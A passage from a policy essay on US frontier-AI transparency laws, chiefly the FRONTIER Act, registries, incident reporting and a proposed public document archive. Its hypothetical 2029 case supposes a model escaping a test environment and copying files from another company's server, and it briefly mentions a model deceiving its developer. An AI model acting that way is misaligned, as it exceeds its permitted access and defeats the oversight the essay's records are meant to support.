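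The public would get only a search page showing whether a developer had registered a given model. This would still be more useful than New York's list of developers, because each model would have a unique identifier that researchers could match to later incidents.

McKernon and colleagues give some convincing reasons for keeping the rest secret, such as protecting the locations of data centres and the identities of staff with access to a model. They also argue that a closed registry would be quicker to set up because it would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from AI companies. That may be good political advice, but a registry that avoids public scrutiny won't do much to hold officials accountable.

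### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares it with the state laws. In July they introduced the draft's rules on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

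The bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divide developers by size:

- **Frontier developers** pass the same computing threshold as in the state laws and, as there, must post transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. They must publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the Under Secretary.
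- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. A licensed outside organization must also assess whether their safety measures are adequate.

Unlike the states' $500 million revenue test, the federal test would also cover a lab that spends billions on training but sells little.

The assessments are the bill's biggest addition. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the federal assessor would judge whether the framework is good enough. At least every six months, the assessor would have to report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer couldn't redact the report first.

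Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would still publish their documents, including redacted audits and assessments, on their own websites, and they wouldn't have to keep old versions online. The government would have to publish only a list of the companies that register, without their contact details, so the Act wouldn't create a public archive of the documents.

The Under Secretary would still build up a large private collection of documents. Companies would have to send redacted copies of their audits and assessments, and a full copy of any other document they publish with redactions. They wouldn't have to send a system card published without redactions, so the government could end up with only the cards that companies had redacted.

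The bill also exempts assessment reports sent to the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act. Read literally, the exemption covers even the redacted version that the company has already published. If the company later deleted that version from its site, officials could refuse to release their copy. The exemption doesn't cover the yearly audits, so a member of the public might obtain one by requesting it.

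The bill would also keep incident reports confidential, but it would require more of them than California does. California requires a report on stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and the federal bill drops that condition. The break-ins of 2026 would probably have counted as loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the term. Developers would have 72 hours to report. Congress and the president would receive a yearly summary without names, and state attorneys general could sign up to see the reports themselves.

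The fines are also higher than those in the state laws. Each day of a violation can be fined separately, at up to $1 million, so publishing a required system card a month late could cost $30 million. Operating without registering would cost $10,000 a day.

Officials could perhaps add an archive later, because the bill lets the Under Secretary set formats and procedures for publications. However, a company could argue in court that a duty to keep old documents is neither a format nor a procedure.

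The bill would probably prevent states such as New York from creating their own public archives, because it stops them from imposing new obligations on developers over risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. LawAI (2026) reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. The July text leaves states free to regulate their own purchases, so a state could still refuse to buy from developers that don't file in a public archive.

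### Bills from late 2026

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19 (Targeted News Service). The full text was to follow, so some of these details may change.

On the same day, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let states add stronger rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, but no registry or archive. The sponsors released a draft of the bill on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. If the final version allows state laws, a state could build an archive even if Congress didn't.

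Other proposals would give officials more information about particular subjects. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on how much of their AI development is done by AI systems, including work that no human reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Narayan's plan for New York would share the state's confidential reports with other states, but not with the public, through a platform that financial regulators already use.

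Some campaigners doubt that disclosure is the right priority. In September a coalition told Senate leaders, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal safety standards. That is a good argument for adding standards, but regulators would also need reliable records to enforce them.

### One model, five years later

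Suppose a very large developer releases a model in March 2029. Its system card reports that the safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests in testing. In April the company finds a mistake and changes the figure to 91% on the same web page. In June the model escapes a test environment and copies files from another company's server, but nobody is hurt. In September the company withdraws the model and deletes the page. A researcher looks for the records in September 2034.

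| | State laws in force by 2029 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Archive run like EDGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First card (99%) | Only if somebody saved it | Only if somebody saved it, or officials release a copy | On file, with its date |
| Edited card (91%) | Only if somebody saved it | Only if somebody saved it, or officials release a copy | On file next to the first |
| Escape in June | Probably no report | An unnamed entry in a summary for Congress | A redacted report, if the law requires one |
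| Outside audit | Company's site, if still there; Illinois has a redacted copy | Company's site, if still there; officials have a redacted copy | On file |
| Withdrawal | No required record | No required record, unless the government ordered it | A dated notice, if the law requires one |
| Company's name | On state lists | On a federal list | On every filing |

The state column assumes that the incident didn't involve the model deceiving its developer. Under the federal bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a dangerous model and would have to publish any final order. If a company voluntarily withdrew its model for the same reason, there would be no such record.

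The two versions of the card matter most. The first gave the share of dangerous requests blocked as 99% and the second as 91%, so for a month customers believed that the model let through 1% of these requests when it let through 9%. The federal bill forbids developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in these reports, so the government would also need evidence of what the company knew in March.

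The EDGAR column includes two conditions because an archive holds only what the law requires companies to file, and California's definition of an incident would probably exclude the escape.

### Attackers and trade secrets

The most serious objection to an open archive is that it could help attackers. McKernon and colleagues warn that test results could show people how to misuse a model or get around its safeguards. System cards already publish many such results, so copying them into an archive would reveal nothing new at first. The danger arises if a company later realizes that a passage in its card is useful to attackers and can't remove it from the archive.

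A ban on deleting documents would need an exception for dangerous passages. The archive could replace each one with a dated note explaining the gap, and the regulator could keep the original. The regulator would have to approve each removal, or companies would use the exception to remove embarrassing passages. New incident reports could stay confidential until the developer has fixed the problem or a set deadline has passed.

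Trade secrets are easier to deal with, because companies could redact them before filing. The main risk is that they redact too much. The FRONTIER Act lets federal officials and participating state attorneys general challenge a redaction in an assessment, and the Under Secretary has 30 days to decide. The bill doesn't specify what happens after that decision, though a company that published an over-redacted report could face a fine. The yearly audits have no equivalent procedure.

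### Small and open-weight developers

The FRONTIER Act's expensive requirements, audits and licensed assessors, apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so cost is a weak objection for most small companies.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have a better complaint. The bill's computing threshold counts both the original training run and any further training that a developer applies to an existing model. On one reading, a start-up that slightly adapts a downloaded frontier model would itself become a frontier developer and have to publish its own transparency report. The Under Secretary must write rules on which modifications count as substantial, which could exempt minor changes. The bill's definition of a frontier developer should also say who is responsible for an adapted model.

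A ban on unregistered models would burden open-weight developers more than a filing duty would. They can't control who downloads their models, and some users would avoid models of uncertain legal status. McKernon and colleagues would apply the ban mainly to businesses, since prosecuting individual users would waste public money.

### Forms that go out of date

Hadfield and colleagues proposed a registration threshold slightly above GPT-4, a level that now looks low. McKernon and colleagues ask for the number of parameters, which becomes a weaker indicator of a model's abilities as training methods improve.

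The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to review the rules for safety frameworks every year and the size thresholds every two years. But officials can only raise the thresholds, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

An archive could accept documents in any format and require only a few fields that are unlikely to become outdated, such as the model version, filing date and company name.

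### Too few people to read the filings

Congress appropriates $15 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. The June draft would have authorized $100 million and higher pay for technical experts, according to a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately.

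The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes a framework in which CAISI would have to test each model before release but couldn't block it, and developers could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The paper concludes that the rule would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to do the testing.

Reading the filings would take less work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would send the Under Secretary about ten scheduled documents a year: two assessments, two responses to them, an audit, four summaries of the risks from internal use and a registration renewal. The institute counts roughly five frontier labs, so they would send about 50 documents a year in total, plus incident reports and some system cards.

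Staff shortages are a better argument against a confidential registry than against a public one. If officials don't read a confidential filing, nobody does, whereas journalists, researchers and rival companies can read a public one. These readers can't impose fines, but they can tell the regulator where to look, as the volunteers who track overdue clinical trials do.

### Free speech

The US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts generally allow laws that require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. They are much stricter with laws that require businesses to express opinions.

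*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) involved a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that these reporting rules probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a duty to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in its review of the June draft that the bill raised free-expression questions, but left them for future work.

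Release dates, version numbers and test results are much closer to ordinary product facts, so a duty to disclose them should be safer in court. A duty to file copies is probably safer still, because the company has already written and published the document. If a court struck down the duty to write safety frameworks, an archive could still collect the ones that companies chose to publish, but some companies might stop writing them.
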